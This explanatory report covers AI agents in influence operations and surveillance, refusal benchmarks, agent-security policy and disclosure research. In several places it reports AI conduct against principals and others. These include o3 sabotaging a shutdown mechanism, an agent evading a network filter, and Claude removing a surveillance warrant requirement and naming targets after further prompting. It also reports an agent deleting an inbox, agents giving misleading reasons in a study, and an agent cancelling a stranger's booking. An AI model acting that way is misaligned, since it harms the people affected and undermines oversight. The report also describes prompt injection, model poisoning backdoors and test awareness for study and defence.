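Groups of AI accounts might help influence operations reach more people. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of cooperating agents that imitate human social behaviour and adapt as they go. Such a swarm could join an online community and make an unusual opinion look widely shared. This is a projection, and Schroeder and Badji (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, find no clear evidence yet that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They distinguish these swarms from people who use AI to write posts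 or manage fake profiles centrally.

The nine influence operations in Anthropic's 2026 report mostly resemble these older forms. The company traced one to a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of the articles drew little response from real readers. A Kenyan operator ordered batches of 50 political posts written to look spontaneous, but they never spread beyond a network of fake accounts and local influencers. The operations with the widest real audiences used established state media or, in the Central African Republic, a radio station. The station broadcast pro-Russian scripts to its listeners every day, and AI made those scripts cheaper to produce.

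These results may understate the danger, because Anthropic stopped some operations before they could build an audience and cannot see everything that happens to content after it leaves Claude. In an operation that more closely resembled the experiments, people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had an agent imitate a real activist, using about 8,400 of his posts, and hold live political conversations with his contacts. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only strangers, so their results do not show how persuasive an AI is when it impersonates someone the other person knows and trusts.

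### Surveillance with fewer people

Monitoring people takes labour, since someone has to read what they write, translate it and compile reports. Anthropic documents several cases in which agents did much of this work. A Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups once needed many teams of analysts, but now has a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. An operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to draft and translate messages while trying to recruit informants on Uyghur armed units in Syria. A Chinese state security bureau tried to find the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

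In Iran, a security unit analysed 155,216 posts and picked out 39 opposition accounts. At ten seconds a post, one person would need about eleven working weeks to read the posts. Part of the time saved is not due to language models, because ordinary software can already map who is connected to whom.

In the largest case, a consultant who was probably working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build Lakana 360, a platform for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. The platform could write an intelligence file on any phone number. Claude removed the warrant requirement from that part of the system at the consultant's request.

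These cases show that officials and contractors used AI to monitor people or to build tools for monitoring them, but not how many arrests followed. Another platform, for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf, was still a pilot when Anthropic banned the account behind it.

The spread of cheap monitoring from known dissidents to everyone else is also a projection. In nearly all the surveillance cases, governments targeted communities they had long watched, although Mali's platform covers far more people. At that scale, a system that wrongly flagged one SIM card in a thousand as suspicious would flag 25,000. Automation might also remove a safeguard by replacing hundreds of analysts, any of whom could refuse an order or leak it.

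### Why securing the agent does not help

Lakana 360 could resist every prompt injection, give each component only the permissions it needs and keep perfect logs, and still be used to persecute people. The usual threat model assumes that the operator is trustworthy and aims to protect the operator's data and instructions. A reference monitor would enforce whatever policy the operator chose, and here the operator had chosen to drop the warrant requirement. Better security would also make it harder for the people being watched to discover the surveillance or interfere with it.

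A threat model can instead start from someone whose phone is being monitored. It would list that person's messages, contacts and freedom as the things to protect, and the intelligence service as the adversary. The controls have to be somewhere the service cannot switch them off. For example, a mobile network could refuse to hand over records without a court order, provided the government cannot overrule it.

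A company that runs a model on its own servers can also help prevent misuse. GTG-1002 operated its agents, but to Anthropic it was also an attacker that had tricked the model, so Anthropic could detect it and ban its accounts. A company can't do this when operators run the model on their own computers.

### What refusals can and cannot do

*SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) tests how often models comply with requests for political and social harm. Its 585 prompts cover seven categories: censorship, historical revisionism, human rights violations, political manipulation, propaganda, surveillance and war crimes. They refer to 34 countries and to events from the 1830s onwards. For four of the categories, the table gives the percentage of answers that an automated classifier labelled harmful when no jailbreak was used.

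| Model | Historical revisionism | Propaganda | Political manipulation | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.9 | 17.6 | 6.2 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 28.1 | 20.3 | 2.5 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.1 | 25.7 | 9.9 | 25.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.5 | 59.5 | 49.4 | 36.0 |

The paper's abstract gives rates of 97% to 98% for Mistral in some categories, but these results are far lower, and rates exceeded 90% only when the researchers attacked the models. The paper's combined score for Mistral, 27.7%, is lower than its score in every category, so it can't be an ordinary average. Weighting the seven categories by number of prompts gives about 43% for Mistral and 2.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. All these models are now old.

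A response counts as compliance only if the model did not refuse and a classifier judged the answer harmful. This doesn't measure whether the answer would work, whether the user could have written it unaided, or whether anyone would act on it. A government with a propaganda ministry, for example, gains little from a model's help with a poster slogan. Of the 585 prompts, 116 are only requests for an opinion, such as whether capitalism or communism is morally superior. A blunt answer to that question is hardly comparable to help with a war crime.

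The benchmark may also miss the most important requests. Pandey and colleagues left out prompts that could plausibly be innocent, but a search tool or database looks much the same whether a shop or a secret police force has ordered it. They also did not test agents with tools or multi-turn conversations. In the Iranian case, Anthropic found that Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but complied with many requests to build surveillance software.

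Refusals stop some misuse, but persistent users can get past them. Claude refused to name real people as militants for the operation in the Central African Republic, which wanted security forces to act against those people. Claude also refused to write a weekly report for a Chinese security operation, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens to target.

Open-weight models weaken this safeguard further, because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone can download and retrain them. When Pandey and colleagues altered the weights of open models in this way, nearly all the models complied with more than 90% of the prompts. Someone who runs a downloaded model also has no account for a company to ban. Mali's platform already ran on local models, so banning the consultant ended Claude's help with the engineering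 but did not stop the platform.

When a stronger model refuses, some operators still have to use a weaker one or do more of the work themselves. Restricting who may use the models most capable of cyberattacks has a similar purpose. These measures achieve less when open models are close behind, or when the task doesn't need a strong model, such as writing fifty political posts.

### Do agents help the other side as much?

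Anthropic argues that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it essential for defence, and its investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data from the GTG-1002 case. This is evidence that AI speeds up investigations, but weaker evidence that it helps defenders more than attackers overall, particularly since it comes from a company that sells to defenders.

Some experiments support using AI against falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and a 2026 study led by Costello which found that models could also persuade people to adopt such beliefs. In the Hackenburg team's own experiments, an automated system extracted factual claims from thousands of conversations and checked them by searching the web. A fact-checker could use a similar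 system, but it would help only if the corrections reached the people who had heard the false claims.

The evidence that agents help dissidents is thinner. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, and the donation experiment makes this plausible for fundraising. But activists under a repressive government also risk arrest. In Anthropic's cases, dissidents appear mainly as targets, and opposition supporters also used Claude to deceive people. A software company can use an agent to find flaws in its own systems, but a Malian journalist cannot use one to remove a phone from the national surveillance platform.

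## Whose security do governments and companies have in mind?

Mali's intelligence service and the people whose phones it monitors all want security, but more of it for one side can mean less for the other. People also want different kinds of security from AI policy. A hospital that uses an agent to book appointments wants to keep thieves out of its patient database. A defence ministry may worry that a foreign state has planted a backdoor in the agent's model. A patient wants an appointment on the same terms as everyone else, and someone to complain to if the agent refuses her one. A policy can make the database and the model safer without giving her either.

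### Two institutes change their names

The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department would handle through other programmes.

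Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, objected that this could leave a whole range of harms unaddressed, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. Agents could cause similar harm. If a booking agent offered fewer appointments to people with foreign names, testers looking for intruders, leaks or crimes would have no reason to notice. The programmes Kyle named are useful because they support remedies for bias and the responsible adoption of AI, but they don't replace specialists who test the most capable models.

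The change narrowed the kinds of harm the institute studies more than the causes, and accidents are still part of its work. Kyle's letter warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and in 2026 the institute disclosed that agents had taken unsanctioned actions in its own tests.

The US followed on 3 June 2025, when the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Yet the department defined much of the centre's work in terms of national security. CAISI was to test for "demonstrable risks" in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for backdoors in adversaries' systems.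 It would also represent the US abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed this as the old institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. The centre's tasks support both readings, since it kept its testing work and gained a role in trade diplomacy. Those roles are in tension, because officials who argue abroad against regulating American models may not welcome a test result that strengthens the case for regulation.

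CAISI has since been renamed again, as CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* describes the order as an attempt to improve the technology's public image. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI, so it does not imply superhuman ability.

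### Three answers about agents

In January 2026, before that second renaming, CAISI published a request in the Federal Register (2026) for information on the security of AI agents. NIST (2026), which houses the centre, said the comments would inform voluntary guidelines. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, counted more than 80 substantive comments.

Many companies saw agent security as an extension of the protection they already give their systems and data. According to the Technology Policy Institute, the most common request was for NIST to add guidance on agents to its existing frameworks. Amazon and Microsoft both asked for this. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) warned that overly prescriptive rules could hold back useful agents without making data safer.

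Policy organisations started from other fears. *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026) was a reply from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) gave the personal views of three researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In May, *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (Mahmood, 2026) set out the position of the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's agenda.

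| Organisation | Main fear | Whom it mainly wants to protect | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | People lose control of agents, even without an attacker | Society at large | Compulsory incident reports; agents that count as untrusted until tested |
| CNAS researchers | Organisations trust agents too little or too much | Businesses and public bodies that use agents | Open standards for agents' identity; research on agents that can sustain themselves |
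| America First Policy Institute | Insecurity slows the use of agents, and China sabotages American models | US companies, agencies and armed forces | Security conditions in defence contracts; guidance for users; funding for research |

Mallah's most distinctive concern is what he calls the synthetic insider, an agent that gathers data, credentials and influence through steps that its permissions allow, none of which breaks a rule on its own. He argues that an agent able to find its way around a large organisation can also learn how the organisation monitors it. He adds that an organisation can lose control of an agent even if the agent never misbehaves. A hospital that has let an agent handle its bookings for years may still be able to switch it off, but have no staff who remember how to manage bookings by hand.

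His evidence includes a test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. He treats such results as the baseline for guidance. They show that a model can behave this way in a constructed test, but not how often an agent used in a hospital would. o3 is also an old model now. The argument about staff skills does not depend on these results.

Mallah wants monitors that can stop an agent without waiting for a person, and limits on how many other agents it can start. But with automatic shutdown, a false alarm could close the hospital's booking desk. He would also make incident reporting compulsory for larger developers and deployments, since organisations have reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI, for example, was slow to report the Medicare break-in.

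Hayum and colleagues see trust as the central problem, because an organisation has to rely on an agent's judgement as well as its code. They predict that without better security, adoption will either stall or grow rapidly until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction. National security appears mostly in their examples, such as a planted file that makes an agent leak classified information. Their other examples involve a hospital database and an online purchasing agent.

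They come closest to Mallah when they discuss "cyberautonomy", an agent's ability to keep running without anyone in charge of it. Such an agent would have to earn money for its hosting, copy itself to other machines and avoid shutdown. They want CAISI to work out which abilities would make this possible.

They also propose that developers sign their agents cryptographically, much as websites use certificates to prove their identity. The signature could show who built an agent and which model it runs, but not whether someone has since hijacked it. The scheme may not work for open models that people run on their own machines. Hayum and colleagues suggest that keeping agents that run on these models out of trusted networks could be an advantage. But a clinic might run its own model so that patients' records never leave the building, and other agents would then have reason to distrust the clinic's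 agent.

Mahmood argues that security would speed up adoption. He recounts how an agent began deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, who had to run to her computer to stop it. His greatest fear is model poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data. In one experiment, 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters. He also describes how a lone Western researcher created a backdoor in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, by planting text in public code repositories.

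A state could presumably do more than one researcher. But these cases do not show that China has poisoned an American model, and Mahmood's evidence about insiders is weaker still. He notes that over 40% of top AI researchers at American companies and research institutions took their first degree in China, and that Chinese law obliges citizens to help its intelligence services. The figure does not measure how many of these researchers spy. A personnel rule based on it would place thousands of people under suspicion because of their origins. Policymakers can overlook this kind of harm when they define security only as the nation's advantage.

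All three papers recommend giving agents only the access they need and keeping reliable logs, so much of the technical advice is the same no matter who is meant to benefit. They differ more on who should read the logs. Mallah wants users to have access. Hayum and colleagues suggest that companies voluntarily keep records of agents' behaviour for perhaps 30 days, under strict access controls. Mahmood has an organisation's own security team in mind. None of these proposals would entitle a patient turned away by the hospital's agent to see the log.

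### What NIST has published since

In February, before the consultation closed, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. In May, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reported wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new threats and that security worries hold back their use. CNAS and the America First Policy Institute make the same point about adoption. It took the summer's incidents to move loss of control, Mallah's concern, up the agenda.

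On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber-defence agency CISA released *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It introduces the term "SI control incident" for cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits. A prompt injection does not count as the main cause, because the attacker instructed the agent. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of the harm in a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target in an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

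A dinner assistant that splits a payment to get around its user's limit fits the definition well if the action is significant enough, regardless of whether the assistant meant to cheat. The definition does not cover an assistant that emails a bank letter because it followed instructions on a web page, though an operator may need to investigate to tell the two cases apart.

Several practices address faults that the summer's incidents exposed: stating an agent's task and limits clearly, stopping agents from communicating outside approved channels, and expecting that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. Another, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, is planting "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone where it should not.

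Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves the people and organisations that agents harm dangerously exposed. Parnes co-founded a security company, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. The agencies did, however, include one practice on coordinating with affected parties, and in another they ask developers to set up a channel for reports from them. Such a channel helps only those who know that an agent harmed them and whose agent it was, and Services Australia knew neither until OpenAI wrote to it.

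The practices also define a control incident by the operator's own limits. If a hospital's agent turned away people with foreign names without breaking any limit its operator had set, the result would be unjust but would not count as a control incident.

NIST released a draft on 9 November that deals with attackers instead. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) is a new edition of the institute's taxonomy of attacks, and NIST (2026) says it concentrates on agentic systems. Comments on the draft close on 18 December.

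### Does national security lower the standard?

Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argued in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that the language of national security can make systems less safe. Engineers have long judged nuclear and defence systems against demanding risk thresholds, the levels of danger that a society is prepared to accept. AI has no comparable agreed thresholds, so developers and some AI safety organisations have promoted their own. Khlaaf and West think an imagined arms race and speculative fears of extinction have distorted these new thresholds. They warn that armed forces will adopt models that would fail the older ones, and that this would damage the national security it was supposed to serve.

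Suppose an established standard allows one dangerous error in a million decisions, but a model's developer can show only that the model makes no more than one in a thousand. At 10,000 decisions a day, the standard allows about one error every 100 days, while the model may make ten a day. An official who believes a rival will deploy a similar system anyway may accept the higher error rate.

Mahmood's paper gives this argument some support. He concedes that developers cannot yet make models as reliable as the government expects weapons and critical infrastructure to be, but he still wants the armed forces to adopt agents faster.

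Mahmood also provides much of the case for the opposing view, that calling AI a security matter brings money and expertise that "safety" did not attract. A defence ministry can refuse to buy a product that fails its requirements, which gives it more power over developers than a voluntary code would. Mahmood wants its contracts to set standards for filtering training data, securing computer systems and hardware, guarding against insiders and auditing models. He suggests that Congress could extend minimum security standards to every large developer and should protect employees who report weaknesses. The NSA also knows about methods of attack that civilian testers may never see.

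So national-security framing can raise a standard as well as lower it. Khlaaf and West's warning matters most when a ministry relaxes a threshold in secret, because nobody outside the ministry can then learn how much risk it accepted or on whose behalf.

### Who gets the strongest tools?

Companies now make similar decisions about access. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, but OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

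The restriction gives defenders a head start. If the chosen testers find a flaw in a common web server and its makers repair it, a small charity that installs the update benefits without using the model. But this depends on the testers examining the right software. A hospital's custom-built booking system may contain its own flaws, which repairs to common products will not remove. The hospital's two-person IT team would have only the public version of the model, while an attacker might obtain a capable model elsewhere.

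Opening access to anyone who claims to be a defender would not solve this, since the group behind the GTG-1002 espionage campaign posed as security testers. A company could instead run the full model itself on systems that an applicant, such as a hospital, has proved it owns. The hospital would get a list of flaws without anyone outside the company getting the tool. The company would still decide which hospitals to serve first and would learn much about their weaknesses.

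### What the rules require of agents

The main rules place duties on developers of powerful models, and those duties reach agents indirectly.

| Rule | Status | Requirements that bear on agents |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding; the Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models must test them against attack, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents |
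| California's frontier AI law | Binding since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a plan for catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers must publish a safety plan and report incidents within 72 hours |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |

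The EU's powers are the strongest. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These rules do little for the patient, because they concern the model and not the hospital's use of it. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses are more relevant to the patient, because they require checks for bias and can cover systems that decide who is eligible for public healthcare. But the EU has postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest, as National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

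California's deadline applies only to grave events, such as a loss of control that injures or kills someone. It probably would not have applied to the Medicare break-in, in which OpenAI found no sign that its agent had reached patient records. Illinois has turned to audits, which could reveal whether a developer's controls work as its published plan describes. A useful audit of an agent would have to cover the scaffold, credentials and test environments as well as the model.

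Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that executives signed the White House accord on the same day as that order. Six companies took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Associated Press described the accord as a promise to "self-police". An outside auditor could find serious problems, but the accord gives no court the power to make a company act on them.

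### Pauses, a probe and a line to Beijing

The companies themselves imposed the most drastic restraints of 2026. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters reported that it had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

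These decisions were costly, which is some evidence that the companies took the danger seriously. The decisions also left the companies to judge when the danger had passed. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. The October practices similarly call for a developer's senior leadership to be satisfied with the risk before work restarts.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law, can demand evidence that companies would rather keep private. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that an official confirmed on 30 September that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Its consumer-protection powers are suited to cases where a company misleads customers about how safe an agent is, but less suited to cases where the victim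 is a foreign agency that was never a customer.

Governments also have reason to fear mistaking an accident for an attack. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry during a test, a prompt explanation might prevent retaliation. But Washington could explain only if the company had noticed and reported the break-in, and reporting control incidents to NIST and the NSA is voluntary under the October practices.

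## How does a research group study safety, security and society together?

Australia learned of the Medicare break-in only because OpenAI reported it. Outside researchers can look for such dangers without waiting for a company to report them, but they often specialise. One team attacks software, another measures a model's mistakes, and a third studies how the systems affect people. A few groups try to combine these kinds of research.

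### From fake evidence to agent networks

The COMPASS research group started work in Tübingen, Germany, in October 2025. It aims for AI that is safe, aligned with human values and robust against manipulation, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Cooperative Machine Intelligence for People-Aligned Safe Systems*, whose title is the group's full name. Its research ranges from what happens inside a single model to how groups of agents behave. Its leader, Sahar Abdelnabi, came from Microsoft, as Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Sahar Abdelnabi starts her position as new group leader* reports.

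In *Research Statement*, Abdelnabi describes "context" as the question that connects her work. Before chatbots became popular, she worked on watermarks that record where an image or text came from, and on software that checks whether a photo shows what its caption claims. She also attacked fact-checking models and found that a single planted piece of evidence could sharply reduce their accuracy, even when the correct evidence was still available. In indirect prompt injection, which she helped identify in 2023, the assistant makes a related mistake by misjudging who its user is.

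She later came to see the injection problem as too narrow for agents that must change their plans in response to what others write. This led her to work on firewalls between agents and on contextual integrity. *PiSAs* (2026), which she co-wrote, tests privacy in agent systems with several users.

Whether a situation is real is also a matter of context. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, a version of their Hawthorne-effect paper, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) compared 2,587 pairs of harmful requests, one with plausible names and web addresses and the other with plainly fictional ones. Qwen3 carried out twice as many of the realistic harmful tasks when the researchers made it less likely to treat them as tests. When the details were fictional, making models more aware of a test raised compliance, so a tester's choice of web address can affect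 the result.

### When the attacker gives no instruction

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) brings the security and privacy work together by using contextual integrity to judge both whether an agent should act on what it reads and what it may disclose. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The statement about approval is not an instruction, and if it is true, the agent should pay. A defence that ignores everything in the email would block a legitimate refund.

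The researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that the user's assistant already had authority to reply, and the other did not. Two of Meta's injection detectors were barely better than chance at telling the versions apart. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B still replied to 54% of the emails that claimed authority. Meta SecAlign, which was trained to resist injections, replied to 88%. But the models also replied to 50% and 85% of the neutral emails, respectively, so the main problem was that they ignored the user's limits with or without a false claim of authority.

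Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed rule can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests, because an attacker can always invent a detail that would justify the action if it were true. This argument depends on the agent being unable to check the detail. If the scaffold can look up the refund in the department's own records, the email's claim no longer matters. The argument is stronger for claims that nobody records, such as that an important client is growing impatient.

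*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) studies a setting with no attacker. In a simulated company, agents assign four employees to two projects. Two data scientists have said in private messages that they refuse to work with a colleague, Bob, because of harassment, but one of them must work with him. Another agent keeps asking why they refuse. Each data scientist's agent can reveal the private reason, mislead the others, refuse to explain or give in.

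Of 140 agents running on open-weight models, 135 tried to avoid Bob, and 107 of those gave false or misleading reasons, although nobody had told them to deceive. Strong confidentiality instructions cut disclosure of the secret from 71% to 1%, but most runs ended without a valid assignment. Because the researchers deliberately blocked easier solutions, such as asking the user or handing over the decision, the result shows what agents may do under pressure. It doesn't measure how often they mislead people in ordinary offices.

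### Imperial College and the 2025 agenda

The AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London grew out of a privacy group and took its present name in November 2025. Its researchers mostly take the attacker's point of view, testing, for example, whether someone can tell if a particular person's record was in a model's training data. They also study jailbreaks, prompt injection and the risks of connecting agents to outside tools. Their work on society covers collusion between pricing programs and ways to detect the unauthorised use of copyrighted text in training. The lab's work has informed United Nations reports and briefs to the US Supreme Court.

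*Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) sets out an agenda for the whole field. It came from a meeting organised by the research funder Schmidt Sciences, the think tank RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks. The agenda's three goals are to protect agents from attack, protect what users entrust to them, and protect other systems from agents built to do harm. Its proposals are more concrete than COMPASS's list of topics. They include an inventory of each agent's components, formal languages for stating what an agent may do, and a realistic shared test environment.

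| | COMPASS | Imperial's lab | 2025 agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual starting point | Whether an agent understands its context | What an attacker can do | What needs protecting |
| Social questions | Manipulation, overreliance, fairness | Privacy, collusion, copyright | Accountability to users; sectors that cannot afford much security |
| Less prominent in its stated plans | Law and appeals | Harm with no attacker | People subject to an agent's decisions |

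The agenda's biggest social gap is that it uses "third parties" mainly to mean the owners of systems that a malicious agent might attack. None of its three goals covers a patient whom a hospital's own agent wrongly turns away.

COMPASS comes closer to addressing that patient's problem. In her statement, Abdelnabi warns that a group of agents might protect itself by ignoring outliers, and that people from minorities could then look like attackers. She also reports that parties with less capable agents got worse deals in her negotiation experiments. But the research group's experiments mostly simulate the people affected, so they cannot show how a real person would experience the harm or seek redress.

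### What to test, and on whom

Researchers who start by assuming an outside attacker may miss harm to other people that benefits the user. Taraz and colleagues recount how, in August 2026, a man asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent cancelled another member's reservation through an unsecured interface and could not undo it. Researchers who measured only whether the user got what he wanted would have counted this as a success. In a threat model for the other member, her reservation would be the thing to protect and the user's agent would be the threat.

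Researchers next decide how much of the system to test. Testing a model alone is cheap and easy to repeat, and with an open model they can also examine its internal activity. But they could not have found EchoLeak this way, because it depended on Microsoft's link filter and list of approved image addresses. Gray Swan's injection contest was a compromise. Dziemian and colleagues gave the models realistic tasks, but some tools returned answers that another model made up or the organisers had written beforehand. Such a test can compare models fairly well but will not find a fault in a real company's software.

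Only a study of real use can show whether people read approval prompts or notice a wrong payment. Such studies are slow, and serious failures may be too rare to appear in them. A sensible project would use quick tests to find likely failures, reproduce them in a copy of the product, and then watch a small number of people use it.

Affected third parties are harder to include because they have not agreed to take part. Researchers should not let an agent cancel strangers' gym bookings as an experiment, but they can recruit volunteers to play the other members, or interview people after real incidents. A simulation can measure how often the agent cancels a booking, while interviews can reveal whether the other member knew that an agent had cancelled hers and whether the gym would listen to her complaint.

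### Reporting a flaw that has no patch

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately so that the supplier has time to fix it before the details are published. Users can install the fix before most attackers know about the flaw. Many published flaws also get a CVE number, a shared identifier that everyone can use to refer to the flaw.

This still works for many faults in agent products. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that after researchers demonstrated attacks on three coding agents, all three vendors released mitigations. Anthropic issued patches and a CVE number for Claude Code. Google changed which content its Gemini command-line agent trusts when it runs unattended.

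Coordinated disclosure, in which researchers warn developers before publishing, works badly when a weakness affects a whole class of models. A researcher may then have to warn a dozen developers, and publishing once the first has fixed its model would expose the other developers' customers. If the only remedy is retraining, which may not stop the attack completely, there is no obvious date when publication becomes safe.

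*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) argues that private reporting makes little sense for a problem that suppliers cannot fix. This is persuasive for another rewording of a known trick, but less so for a new way of getting data out of a product, which the supplier can often close. Early warning can also help with a general weakness. Abdelnabi's team told Microsoft and OpenAI about indirect prompt injection, and according to her statement, Microsoft made it a priority in its bug bounty and OpenAI trained models to resist it. A useful test for private reporting is whether any recipient can reduce the harm before attackers learn of the flaw.

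The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, goes further. It believes that nobody can fix these flaws within the model, and advises organisations not to use agents at all in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. If that is right, it may be most important to warn customers before they install an agent.

Companies do not always warn customers about security flaws in their AI agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the three companies paid researchers for finding flaws but published no advisories. Without an advisory, customers running an old version have little reason to update.

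Finding where to report a flaw can also be difficult. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI suppliers and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Of the policies that addressed these risks, 71% included prompt injection in their scope and only 27% included jailbreaking.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared twelve reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Someone who finds a flaw in many models has to complete several forms, because recipients do not normally pass reports on. The group's own system, FLARE-AI, produces one standard report that a researcher can send to several developers and coordinating bodies at once. This saves work and should speed up warnings, but it cannot fix the flaw, and each additional recipient makes a leak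 slightly more likely.

### Legal protection, access and money

A safe harbour is a supplier's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its testing rules. Such promises can exclude much of the research on agents. Barton-Cooper writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that probing a model for harmful outputs breaks developers' usage policies, while security programmes often do not cover jailbreaks. Researchers may also have to sign confidentiality agreements that stop them from publishing.

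Agents create a further difficulty because they act on other companies' systems. A developer can promise not to sue a tester, but it cannot make that promise on behalf of a shop whose website the agent visits. Testers can avoid this problem by building a copy of the shop, though the test is then less realistic. Some evidence is also legally risky to hold. Possessing child sexual abuse images can be a crime whatever the tester intended, yet only one of the twelve systems that Longpre and colleagues compared had guidance on reporting them, and only three allowed anonymous reports.

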